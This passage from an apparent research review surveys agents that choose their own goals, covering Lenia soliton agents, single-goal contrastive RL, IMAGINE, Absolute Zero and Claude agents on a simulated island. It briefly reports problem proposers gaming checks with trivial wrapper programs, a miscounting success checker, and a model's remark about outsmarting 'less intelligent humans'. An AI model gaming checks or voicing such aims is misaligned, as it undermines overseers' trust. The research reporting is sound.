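where M is the current mass, τ the target and N the number of cells. On the 64 × 64 grid, being 41 units away from the target costs 0.1 per step, the same as one intervention at c = 0.1. The cheapest way to hold the mass steady is to create a pattern that sustains itself. CARL learned to make solitons for this reason, although the reward doesn't mention them.

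To check for solitons, the researchers let each final pattern run for 5,000 steps without intervention. CARL produced solitons more often, and under more of the 85 training rules, than simple strategies that added or removed mass without learning where to place it. It also found solitons under rules it had not trained on.

A second agent learned to steer 24 of these solitons in given directions. Its accuracy was measured by the cosine of the angle between the soliton's movement and the target direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.91 for directions used in training, whether or not the soliton was new. It fell to 0.81 for new directions, and to 0.76 when both the soliton and the direction were new. A policy that learns from self-selected goals can also take goals from a person. In training, the agent drew its own goals and kept each one for a whole episode, but people later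 used it to guide solitons through a maze by changing the target direction as they went.

### Who supplies the goal space

People defined the goal spaces of all three systems, even if nobody can list an open-ended world's goals in advance. They wrote the four types of goal for the arm, the verbs and objects for Little-Zoo, and the three-part goals for CARL. Cvjetko and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of mass as a target reflects a designer's intuition about Lenia.

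A partial answer is that a goal space is much easier to write than a list of useful goals. In Little-Zoo, two verbs and 25 objects produced 19.5 million goals, and the designers could let the agent discover which were possible. But the agent can't aim for anything outside that space, such as growing two lions. That requires an agent that invents goals, such as IMAGINE.

Choosing independently can also be a disadvantage when a goal needs more than one agent. Nisioti and colleagues give the example of a door that opens only when two agents each bring a matching key. If two agents draw independently from 100 such goals, they choose the same one in only 1% of episodes. In their experiments, agents that chose independently did not master the full range of goals. Agents did better when one sent a message about its goal and the other used the message to choose its own. They then did as well as agents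 whose goals a central system had matched.

### Measuring a self-built repertoire

An agent that chooses its own goals could score well by choosing easy ones, so its success rate on those goals says little about how much it has learned. There is no agreed alternative. The survey by Colas and colleagues proposes several measures:

| What to measure | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | count the states or interesting interactions the agent reaches | a person decides which interactions are interesting |
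| Generalisation | test goals withheld from training | a person decides which goals are relevant |
| Transfer | measure how fast the agent learns later tasks | the agent was not preparing for those tasks |
| Robustness | add distractors, impossible goals or changes to the environment | the result depends on the disturbances chosen |
| Internal organisation | examine the goal encodings and the order of learning | a tidy organisation doesn't guarantee useful skills |

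The survey proposes that people should ultimately be able to interact with a trained agent, set it goals and look for what it does well. It acknowledges that this involves subjective judgement, and also calls for objective measures so that researchers can compare methods.

An agent's success rate on a fixed set of goals can depend on how the goals are weighted. The *MAGELLAN* experiments give equal weight to the four types of achievable goal, so an agent that can do everything except grow carnivores scores 75%. Carnivore goals make up only about 0.5% of the achievable training goals, so the same agent would score about 99.5% if every achievable goal counted equally.

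## One fixed goal and no curriculum: the single-goal experiments

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave a simulated robot arm the same hard goal in every episode, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The arm learned simpler skills along the way and reached the goal more often than an arm that practised a range of goals chosen by people. Two earlier results suggest instead that an agent with one hard goal should practise others too. The agents of Forestier and colleagues learned to control a target object sooner if they also practised with other objects, and the 2017 robot arm learned faster when its targets varied.

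### One change to contrastive learning

The agent uses contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a critic scores how likely an action is to lead to a given state. In the original version, people supplied a range of goals, and the agent pursued different ones in different episodes. Liu and colleagues changed only this part. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy for one episode with the target state g\* as its goal, and store the episode.
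2. Train the critic to tell the real futures of stored steps from random ones.
3. Train the policy to choose actions with high scores, using states from stored episodes as goals.

The goal is therefore fixed when the agent acts but varies when it learns. The results got worse when the researchers also used g\* as the only goal in step 3.

They had not expected the method to work, and wrote that it "seems like it should be terrible at exploration". Before the first success, no stored episode contains g\*, so the critic has no example of an action that led there and its scores for g\* should be meaningless. The agent also can't tell from a failed episode whether it came close, and nothing in the three steps obviously makes it try anything new.

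### Results on four tasks

In three of the tasks, a simulated arm has to move a block from one bin to another, put a lid on a box, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point has to find its way through a spiral maze. An episode counts as a success if the agent comes close enough to the goal at any moment. Random actions never succeeded, so luck alone can't explain the first successes:

| Task | Successes with random actions | Episodes to first success with a single goal (average) |
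|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Block between bins | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

The comparison agents used the same algorithm but drew their goals evenly from a human-designed set of easy, medium and hard ones. On all four tasks, the single-goal agents succeeded considerably more often on the hard goal. Liu and colleagues report success rates as learning curves, without final percentages, but all five single-goal training runs solved each of the arm tasks. When the researchers replaced the hard goal in the spiral maze with one near the start, the two methods did equally well, so the advantage seems to depend on the goal being hard.

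The skills appeared in a similar order in all three arm tasks. The arm first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and carry it. Some of its behavior didn't help with the task, such as pushing the block far away or punching the lid so that it flipped over. Once the arm succeeded regularly, it moved the object to fewer new positions.

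Different training runs also found different solutions. In the bin task, one arm pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin, while another lifted it and gently dropped it in. A third used either method, depending on where the block started.

The choice of algorithm matters as much as the choice of goal. With the same single goal, the standard algorithm SAC hardly ever succeeded, whether its reward was sparse, sparse with hindsight relabelling, or dense. RIS, which proposes its own subgoals halfway to the target, also hardly ever succeeded, except in the spiral maze. The critic's architecture matters too. When Liu and colleagues replaced its two encoders with a single network that took all the inputs together, the single-goal agent did worse than the agent with a range of goals.

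### How an unseen goal can guide exploration

Liu and Eysenbach took up the question of why this works in a follow-up study, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. The explanation starts from the critic's score, u(s,a) · v(g), where u encodes the state and action and v encodes the goal. In this version, all the vectors have length 1. Assume that training has made u(s,a) equal to the average of v(s′) over the future states s′ that follow the action. Then

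u(s,a) · v(g) = E[ v(s′) · v(g) ].

The product v(s′) · v(g) measures how similar a state's vector is to the goal's. Training samples future states with the usual discount weights, so states closer in time are drawn more often, and the right-hand side is proportional to a discounted sum of similarities along the agent's path. A policy that maximises the score therefore behaves as if it were rewarded at every step for being in a state that resembles the goal. This implicit reward exists even if the agent has never reached the goal, and it changes as the encoders learn.

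At first, the encoder gives nearly the same vector to every state, so every state resembles the goal. Training then lowers the similarity of the states the agent visits. To see why, suppose each vector has a component c in the direction of v(g), and the remaining parts of unrelated states' vectors are at right angles to each other. A perfectly matched real future then scores 1 and a random one scores c². At c = 0.9 the scores are 1 and 0.81, which are hard to tell apart. At c = 0 they are 1 and 0. The critic is trained to separate real futures from random ones, which pushes c towards zero for the states in its data. States the agent has not visited keep more of their original similarity to the goal, so the agent favours them.

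The first success reverses the process because the goal now appears in the data as a real future of the steps that led to it. The vectors along that path therefore move towards v(g), and the agent follows the path again.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove the decline in similarity only for an idealised case, in which the goal's vector never changes and all states start out equally similar to it. They compare the process to R-MAX, a classic algorithm that assumes every unfamiliar state gives the highest possible reward until experience corrects that assumption. Unlike R-MAX, the contrastive agent was not designed to be optimistic.

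The effect also appears without neural networks. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three places, the researchers stored a vector of 16 numbers for each state. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most were the least similar to the goal, and afterwards they were the most similar. When the researchers instead stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much data and still ended with a low success rate. A likely reason is that the stored similarity between a state and the goal can't change until the goal appears in the data, whereas changing a state's vector changes its similarity to every other state, including the goal.

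### Interventions in a maze

If similarity drives the agent, changing the vectors should change where it goes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this and related predictions in a maze of four rooms:

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gave a patch of one room the goal's vector | The agent visited that room far more, and often made a detour to the patch on its way to the real goal |
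| Gave one room the opposite of the goal's vector | The agent avoided the room and found another route |
| Moved the starting point closer to the goal | The agent went to the nearest area of high similarity, even when it could have reached the goal by a shorter path |
| Used a random vector that matched no state as the goal | The agent explored room after room, and similarity fell first in the rooms it visited first |
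| Drew a new random vector as the goal for each episode | Similarity did not fall to zero, and the agent often got trapped in small areas |

The first two tests are the strongest evidence for the explanation, because they changed only the vectors, not the maze. The last test suggests why a range of goals can do worse than a single goal. An agent with a fixed goal keeps moving to states that still resemble that goal, and the contrast with these new states pushes the vectors of familiar states further from it. An agent whose goals keep changing also visits states that don't resemble the target, which weakens this effect.

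There is less evidence for the robot arm. In the bin task, the hand moved towards areas of high similarity, and the similarity there then fell, as the explanation predicts. But the researchers only observed this pattern and did not intervene to test it.

### Teams and towers

One goal can also be enough for a team. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave groups of units in a StarCraft simulation the shared goal of reducing the enemy's total health to zero. Every unit used the same policy but acted on its own observations. The units first fled, then learned to stand still and shoot, and later learned to concentrate their fire on one target.

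The method's best win rates in five standard battles ranged from 84% to 100%. MAPPO, a common algorithm for teams, reached 36% in one battle and never won in the other four. But MAPPO received rewards only for winning, whereas such algorithms usually also receive them for damaging the enemy. In battles with random starting positions and unit types, MAPPO did better with teams of five and the single-goal method did better with teams of ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness helped MAPPO explore.

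Contrastive learning has more trouble when a robot has to touch things. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because contact is brief. In air hockey, the paddle affects the puck only when they collide, so most of the future states in the training data come from before the hit or long after it. They drew more future states from moments when the robot and the object were about to touch or had just touched. This improved results by about 20% on average in simulation and raised a real air-hockey robot's success rate from 25% to 60%. The method requires a person to specify roughly how close counts as contact.

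Building with blocks is harder still. In *BuilderBench*, Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025) trained six algorithms from scratch, including contrastive learning, to build structures with up to four cubes. None had any success on the most complex structures. These experiments used dense rewards, so they don't test single-goal exploration directly. Agents that chose their own goals didn't solve the problem either. MEGA, which favours rarely visited states, completed both one-cube tasks but made almost no progress on three-cube tasks.

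A year later, Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, trained an agent to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Exploration methods that reward novelty did not produce a single eight-cube tower in a billion steps. The new method adds subgoals, which the paper calls waypoints:

1. The encoder represents each state as a point on a sphere, and a learned rotation represents one stage of progress.
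2. The program compares different numbers of rotations and favours the number that best aligns the current state with the goal. Three rotations, for example, mean three stages and two waypoints.
3. It calculates the waypoints by dividing the arc between the two points evenly, after allowing for the rotations.
4. The policy receives one of the waypoints as its goal, and the program plans again after a fixed number of steps.

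A nearby goal may need no waypoints, and using the same number of waypoints for every goal made the results much worse. On the hardest task of this kind, a person supplies only the finished tower as the goal, and the agent again chooses its own intermediate goals to reach it.

### What the agent doesn't explore

Single-goal exploration is selective. Bastankhah and colleagues added a third dimension to the four-room maze, which the agent could move through freely but which was irrelevant to the goal. After 300,000 steps, the single-goal agent had visited 40% of the enlarged maze, while an agent with a novelty bonus had visited 65%. When they instead filled one room with random noise, the figures were 36% and 91%. Ignoring irrelevant places saves time when the target is known, but an agent that is supposed to find out everything it can do may miss places where it would have learned other skills.

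The evidence for a wider repertoire is limited. Liu and colleagues tested the single-goal arms on the easier goals from the human-designed range, and the arms could reach many of them, especially in the lid and peg tasks. But those goals lie on the way to the hard one. An arm that learned to lift a lid to put it on a box may not have learned to stand the lid on its edge.

The method also needs a goal the agent can reach. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal, got stuck and left many places unvisited. Bastankhah and colleagues' simpler agent, which used no neural network, also had a goal that didn't exist, but it explored its whole maze and then wandered at random once no state resembled the goal any more. An agent that selects goals by learning progress would have moved on to something it could learn.

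The competing agents in these experiments drew from a fixed set of goals regardless of how well they were already doing on each. None selected goals by learning progress, as CURIOUS and MAGELLAN do, so the results are stronger evidence against curricula that ignore the agent's performance than against those two methods.

Someone also has to know the target in advance. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to make one particular molecule and would rather not list easier ones for the agent to practise on. A single goal suits that chemist, but it doesn't help the company that leaves its robots in the offices to find out what they can do there, because the company has no goal state to give them.

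## Goals the agent invents: IMAGINE and Absolute Zero

CURIOUS and MAGELLAN choose only from goals that people have already defined. An agent that invents goals needs its own way to tell whether it has reached them, because no designer wrote a test for them. IMAGINE, a system from 2020, makes new goals by recombining words it learned from a simulated caregiver. Absolute Zero, from 2025, is a language model that writes programming problems for itself and runs code to check the answers.

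### How IMAGINE learns what a sentence means

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built IMAGINE for a simple two-dimensional world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. The agent can move around, grasp objects and make living things grow. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. Sentences that start with "go", "grasp" or "grow" describe 256 achievable goals, such as "grasp red cat".

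The agent begins without any language or goals. After each episode, a program called the social partner describes what the agent has done. If the description is "you grasp red door", the agent adds "grasp red door" to the goals it can pursue. The partner also places the necessary objects in the scene once the agent has chosen a goal, but it never gives instructions or rewards. The researchers kept 64 of the 256 goals for testing, so the partner never mentions them.

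The system has four learned or growing parts:

1. A language encoder turns each sentence into a list of 100 numbers.
2. A reward function judges whether the scene satisfies a sentence. It learns from the partner's descriptions, and counts every known goal that the partner did not mention as a failure.
3. A goal generator supplies the next goal, drawing equally from the partner's sentences and the agent's own inventions.
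4. A goal-conditioned policy learns to reach the goals through hindsight relabelling, with the reward function deciding which other goals a past episode achieved.

The reward function and the policy each apply one small network to every object and combine the results, so what the agent learns about a lion carries over easily to a cow.

### New goals from old words

If two known sentences differ by only one word, IMAGINE treats the two words as interchangeable. The goals "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" suggest that "grow" can replace "grasp", so "grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree". The agent can achieve this goal, although the partner never tells it that plants can grow. The same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which is impossible. Other swaps produce nonsense such as "go left right".

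The rule yields 136 new sentences, 56 of which are achievable. They cover all the withheld goals except eight that contain the word "flower", which the agent can't use because its partner never does.

Goals about growing plants show how an agent can learn from a goal it has invented. Before practising these goals, the agent brought plants food as often as water, since either works for animals. But the reward function had learned to detect growth mainly from the change in an object's size, so it rewarded the agent only for bringing water. With practice, the agent brought water more often, because it could already recognise growth and use that to correct its method.

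Agents that invented goals succeeded at 76% of the withheld goals on average, compared with 51% for agents that did not. They also explored more. Colas and colleagues measured this by counting interactions that a person would see as purposeful, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. The agents with invented goals performed more of the withheld interactions and more often brought food or water to furniture, as a child might try to feed a doll.

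The quality of the invented goals mattered more than their number. Inventing goals still significantly improved success on the withheld goals when the researchers removed half of the invented goals at random, but the improvement was no longer significant when they doubled the number of unachievable ones. Invention also did not help an agent whose policy processed the whole scene at once instead of object by object, which reached 15% of the withheld goals with invention and 17% without.

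Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* when recombining words is likely to help. Picking up a carrot takes nearly the same actions as picking up an apple, so an agent that can do one can learn the other more easily. They also suggest that a pretrained language model could supply common sense to guide the agent's exploration. IMAGINE's designers deliberately left one out because they wanted to model how a child starts out.

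### Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves the problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a single pretrained language model two roles, which they trained together. As the proposer, the model writes programming problems, and as the solver, it attempts them. The "zero" means that no person wrote any of the problems or answers used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and people wrote the prompts for both roles.

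Each problem is built from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. The solver has to find whichever part is missing:

| Problem type | What the solver receives | What it must find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | program and input | the output | compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | program and output | an input | runs the program on the proposed input |
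| Induction | some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | the program | runs the proposed program on these inputs and on others that the solver has not seen |

Suppose the program squares a number, the input is 3 and the output is 9. In the abduction version, the solver can answer either 3 or −3, because both give 9. In the induction version, the solver is tested on unseen inputs, so it can't succeed by listing the answers it was shown.

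For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives six earlier problems and a request to write something different. For induction, it receives an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The system then runs the program in Python and accepts the problem only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of forbidden modules and gives the same output twice. The process started from one program that returned its input unchanged.

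### Rewarding problems of the right difficulty

The solver attempts each new problem eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The reward is 0 if the solver never solves the problem or solves it all eight times. With two successes, the reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The highest possible reward is 0.875, for a problem that the solver gets right exactly once.

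A very hard problem is still a poor choice for the proposer, because all eight attempts may fail. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

where the second term removes the reward for cases with no success. The expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26. The best problems for the proposer are therefore ones that the solver gets right roughly a quarter of the time.

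This reward measures only a problem's difficulty, though Zhao and colleagues intend it to capture how much the solver can learn from the problem. It can therefore favour problems on which practice never helps, as can a rule that selects goals of intermediate difficulty. For example, a true-or-false question that the solver can only guess gives the proposer an average reward of about 0.50.

### What the training achieved

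In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one of them specialised in code, for 500 steps. They tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six sets of mathematics problems. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
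|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model reached an overall score of 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. The Coder model led because it did fairly well in both coding and mathematics. Several models trained on mathematics problems did better in mathematics alone, the best scoring 45.8.

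The gains in mathematics are nonetheless striking, since all the practice problems were about programs. Models trained on human-written coding problems improved by only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. However, some of the tests are small, and one extra correct answer on either of the two 30-question AIME competition sets adds 3.3 points to that set's score.

Training the model to propose good problems added only 1.4 points to its overall score. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 with the full method. When the researchers trained it only as a solver and prompted it to propose problems, it scored 45.4. With only deduction problems, it scored 43.3. Extra rewards for varied or complicated programs made no significant difference.

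The proposer often wrote comments explaining what its programs did. The researchers removed these comments to make the problems harder, but this unexpectedly caused a significant drop in performance. They suggest that the comments had acted as hints, making some otherwise impossible problems solvable.

Absolute Zero also reports a safety concern, which it calls the "uh-oh moment". While designing a convoluted program, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The prompt had asked for a difficult problem to serve as an IQ test, so the remark may mostly exaggerate the instructions. But the researchers saw several such passages, and they conclude that a system that needs no human-written problems still needs human oversight. Checking answers with Python would not reveal this kind of reasoning, because the resulting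 program can be valid.

### Whether the improvement continues

Later work found that the problems get harder during training, but that learning tends to stall. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that Absolute Zero's answers become less varied as training goes on, as happens in ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Variety declined more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

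R-Zero, another system from 2025, sets itself questions in ordinary language. It has no Python check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's progress typically stopped or reversed after three rounds. R-Zero penalises similarly worded questions only within a batch, so old questions kept coming back. Questions with different wording also often needed the same reasoning. For instance, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can have the same solution as one about cars and wheels.

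Li and colleagues therefore translate each question into a short program and compare it with the programs from all earlier rounds. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero and 46.4 for Absolute Zero. The solver trained for only 15 steps per round, so the result doesn't show that improvement would continue for long. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise found that the variety of problems stagnates early, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that the usual measures of variety don't detect this.

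In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model that proposed arithmetic problems during training produced a more varied set and learned better than one that wrote 6,400 problems beforehand.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how such training fails. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of Python programs that it wrote itself. In some runs, a filter rejected any program that crashed or gave different outputs when run twice. In others, every readable program entered the training data. They also varied whether the solver was rewarded for being correct or for agreeing with its own other answers.

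In this experiment, filtering the problems affected accuracy more than checking the answers did. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward. The training data filled up with programs whose output could change between runs, so the solver learned little even when rewarded for correct answers. When rewarded for agreement, it learned to repeat the same answer, right or wrong.

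The filter did not prevent stagnation. Learning was fast for about 160 steps, then slowed, and stopped after about 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems met the requirements for entering the data, which were to be new, valid and suitably difficult. Letting some faulty programs through did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding problems from outside.

Some evidence supports using outside material. *SPADE* (2026) describes PasoDoble, a system that draws on a knowledge base of pretraining text and kept improving beyond the point where R-Zero levelled off. But supplying outside material only at the start may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues started Absolute Zero with human-written coding problems, it did better on coding at first but levelled off at about the same score as without them.

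Proposers can also end up generating useless problems. Zhao and colleagues tried requiring new programs to build on old ones, hoping to make them steadily harder, but the model often wrote a program that called the old one and returned its result unchanged. Pu and colleagues cite a later system, Self-Guided Self-Play, whose designers found similar cheating and added a third role that scores each problem for relevance.

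### Judging which problems are interesting

A problem can be new, valid and suitably difficult without being worth solving. An agent controlling a robot arm could keep inventing goals that differ by only a millimetre, and a language model could keep writing pointless puzzles. *OMNI* (2023) and its successor *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) use language models to predict which new tasks people would find interesting. OMNI-EPIC also writes code to create the environments for its tasks.

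Such a judgement draws on what people have written, so it may favour familiar tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns of a similar bias in proposers, which tend to propose neat, familiar tasks rather than rare ones that demand more thought. An agent can also know that a task is interesting without knowing whether it has completed the task.

### The checker limits what an agent can invent

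An agent can't learn from attempting a goal if it has no way to judge whether it succeeded. The survey of autotelic agents by Colas and colleagues therefore treats learning to judge success as part of generating goals. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which can generate unlimited training data but need reliable checking to make it useful. The rules of Go provided reliable checking for AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play at a superhuman level without human games.

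Both agents are limited in the kinds of goal they can pursue, not in how many. Absolute Zero can write endless problems about programs, but it can't set itself the goal of writing code that a beginner would find easy to read, because running the code doesn't measure that. It also can't practise on programs that involve chance, which Zhao and colleagues excluded to keep the checking simple. IMAGINE is limited by what its reward function can recognise. On a scale where 1 means no missed successes and no false ones, the function scored 0.98 for goals that the partner had described and 0.64 for the withheld goals.

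One response is to use a learned judge with broader abilities, as SIMA 2 did when it practised tasks set by Gemini. This allows almost any goal that a sentence can express, but the judge's mistakes then affect the choice of problems as well as the grading. Suppose a task is impossible, but the judge wrongly accepts a quarter of the solver's attempts. Under Absolute Zero's reward, the task would look almost ideal and earn the proposer about 0.65 on average. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* concludes that difficulty remains poorly defined wherever success can't be observed.

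The other reply is to let the model write the checker too. Absolute Zero already does this in its abduction problems, because the program the proposer writes also tests the solver's answer. Such a program can express many kinds of condition. In one demonstration, Zhao and colleagues wrote a function that returns "true" only for the two numbers that solve a well-known logic puzzle. They asked the trained model for an input that would return "true", and it correctly answered 4 and 13. A model could write functions like this for itself.

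*Tempo-Zero* (2026) extends program-based checking to questions about videos. The model writes new questions and wrong answer options, but the right answer comes from a record of verified events, so the system needs no learned judge. This limits the questions to what the record contains.

A test that the model writes may still not match its goal. For example, an empty table can pass a test for a tidy one. A person or another model has to compare the test with the goal, although reviewing one test may take much less work than grading thousands of answers.

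## No goal given: language-model agents on a simulated island

IMAGINE and Absolute Zero each contain a part for producing goals. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) had no such part and was given no task. Thirteen copies of the agent, called Eko, each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island with a body to control and files for notes. They climbed, built, drew and invented games, and their notes made them better at most of the tasks the researchers set afterwards. Other studies that let language models choose their own goals found much less variety, which makes it harder to say where the island agents' goals came from.

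### The island and the instructions

Eko is the coding assistant Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, connected to a simulated body. The island has eleven flat-topped hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest hill is the Spire. The agent can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. It receives a text list of every object's position, size and colour, but no images. There is no score. The one hidden feature is that throwing the rock hard creates up to eight new cubes.

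Each session begins with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stops, a program replies, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." After an hour, the program clears the conversation and puts every object back in its place. The agent keeps only its files, which include a log of events, a file for knowledge and techniques, and any programs it has written. In runs without these resets, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

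A separate personality file, SOUL.md, describes the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring. The project's web page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, sums this up as "a curious disposition and no goal". Other instructions also shape behaviour. For example, the template for the knowledge file suggests marking beliefs as verified or as hypotheses, and noting what would refute a hypothesis. When the agents record experiments, they use a format the researchers gave them.

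### Goals the agents set, and how they judged them

The agents started from identical conditions and soon diverged. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, one in the second hour and another only in the last. Agent 9 spelled "EKO" on the ground with 31 cubes, bowled the rock at ten cubes and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures, such as a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It chose each new subject by checking which shapes were missing from its list of earlier ones.

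Some of these goals had a strict test. Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a structure it had built and set out to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Agent 13's "Grand Slam" required placing a cube on top of each of the eleven hills in one session. Other goals, such as agent 9's memorial to a ring it had thrown into the sea, had no test beyond the agent's own opinion.

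Agent 10 changed its test after an apparent success. It was trying to juggle two blocks, throwing each one up and catching it on the way down, and had written a program to count the catches. The program reported 50 cycles without a drop in a total of 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent worked out that a block stays within reach for about 80 milliseconds after a throw, so from the second cycle on, the program had been grabbing blocks that had barely moved. The agent cancelled the record, concluded that an earlier ten-cycle record was also mostly false, and added a waiting time. It then completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

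The original count was a goal-achievement function that did not match the goal. An agent that cared only about the count would have had no reason to look further. But Cloos and colleagues chose this episode as a striking example, and the agents did not always check their work so well. One agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

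### Without the curious persona, and with other models

Five more Opus 4.7 agents ran without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, these agents still had the memory templates and still received the message to continue doing whatever they wanted. The comparison is also coarse, because it is based on whether each kind of activity appears in an agent's final notes, not on how much time the agent spent on it.

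Changing the model had a larger effect. Five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the full prompt and SOUL.md. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, which may account for part of the difference. The Opus 4.7 agents pursued a wide range of activities even without the curious persona, which was not enough to produce such a range with the other two models.

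Less capable Claude models also played less. A language-model judge scored the first ten hours of each run for four signs of play: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals the agent readily changes or drops. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

### Testing what the agents had learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the 13 agents four tasks, with one hour for each in a fresh copy of the island. They compared the results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents whose memory files contained only the blank templates.

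| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No island experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | similar overall, and every agent passed 4 blocks |

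Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so the first task depends on knowing that the rock produces more cubes. Sixteen towers standing at once require 80 cubes, at least 68 of them from the rock. One inexperienced agent built two towers, declared the goal met because twelve cubes were not enough for a third, and kept exploring. It then noticed a new cube beside the rock, worked out its source, and finished with five towers. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 versus 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

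The test shows that 30 hours on the island helped, but not that self-chosen goals were the reason. The study has no comparison group of agents that spent the same time on assigned tasks, or moving around at random and taking notes, and such agents might have made the same discovery about the rock.

Editing the notes gives more direct evidence of how the experience helped. The researchers took three agents, erased every mention of one belief from each agent's memory, and ran the original and edited versions five times on each task:

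| Agent | What the researchers erased | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | throwing the rock hard makes new cubes | fell from six towers to two on average; no change on the other tasks |
| 7 | blocks must be thrown into place, because placing them is unreliable (false) | built taller towers |
| 1 | throwing during a jump sends a block higher | took 19 minutes instead of 1 to land a block on the Spire, but got more objects onto it |

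Agent 1 probably did better at collecting objects because, without the throwing technique, it carried them up and placed them, which is slower but more reliable. Agent 12 wrote in its notes that jumping barely lifts the body, labelled this false claim "verified", and advised against wasting time on climbing. It followed this advice for the rest of its 30 hours and again in the tests, so it never collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

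The throwing technique was new to the researchers too. While writing the simulator's code, GPT-5.5 had added a rule that a thrown object gains 35% of the thrower's velocity. Six agents discovered the effect. Agent 1 found that when it threw a block while rising, the block reached a height of 32, compared with about 20 from a standing throw. It predicted that a throw while falling would go lower than the standing one, and measured 16.

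### A fixed network and a changing policy

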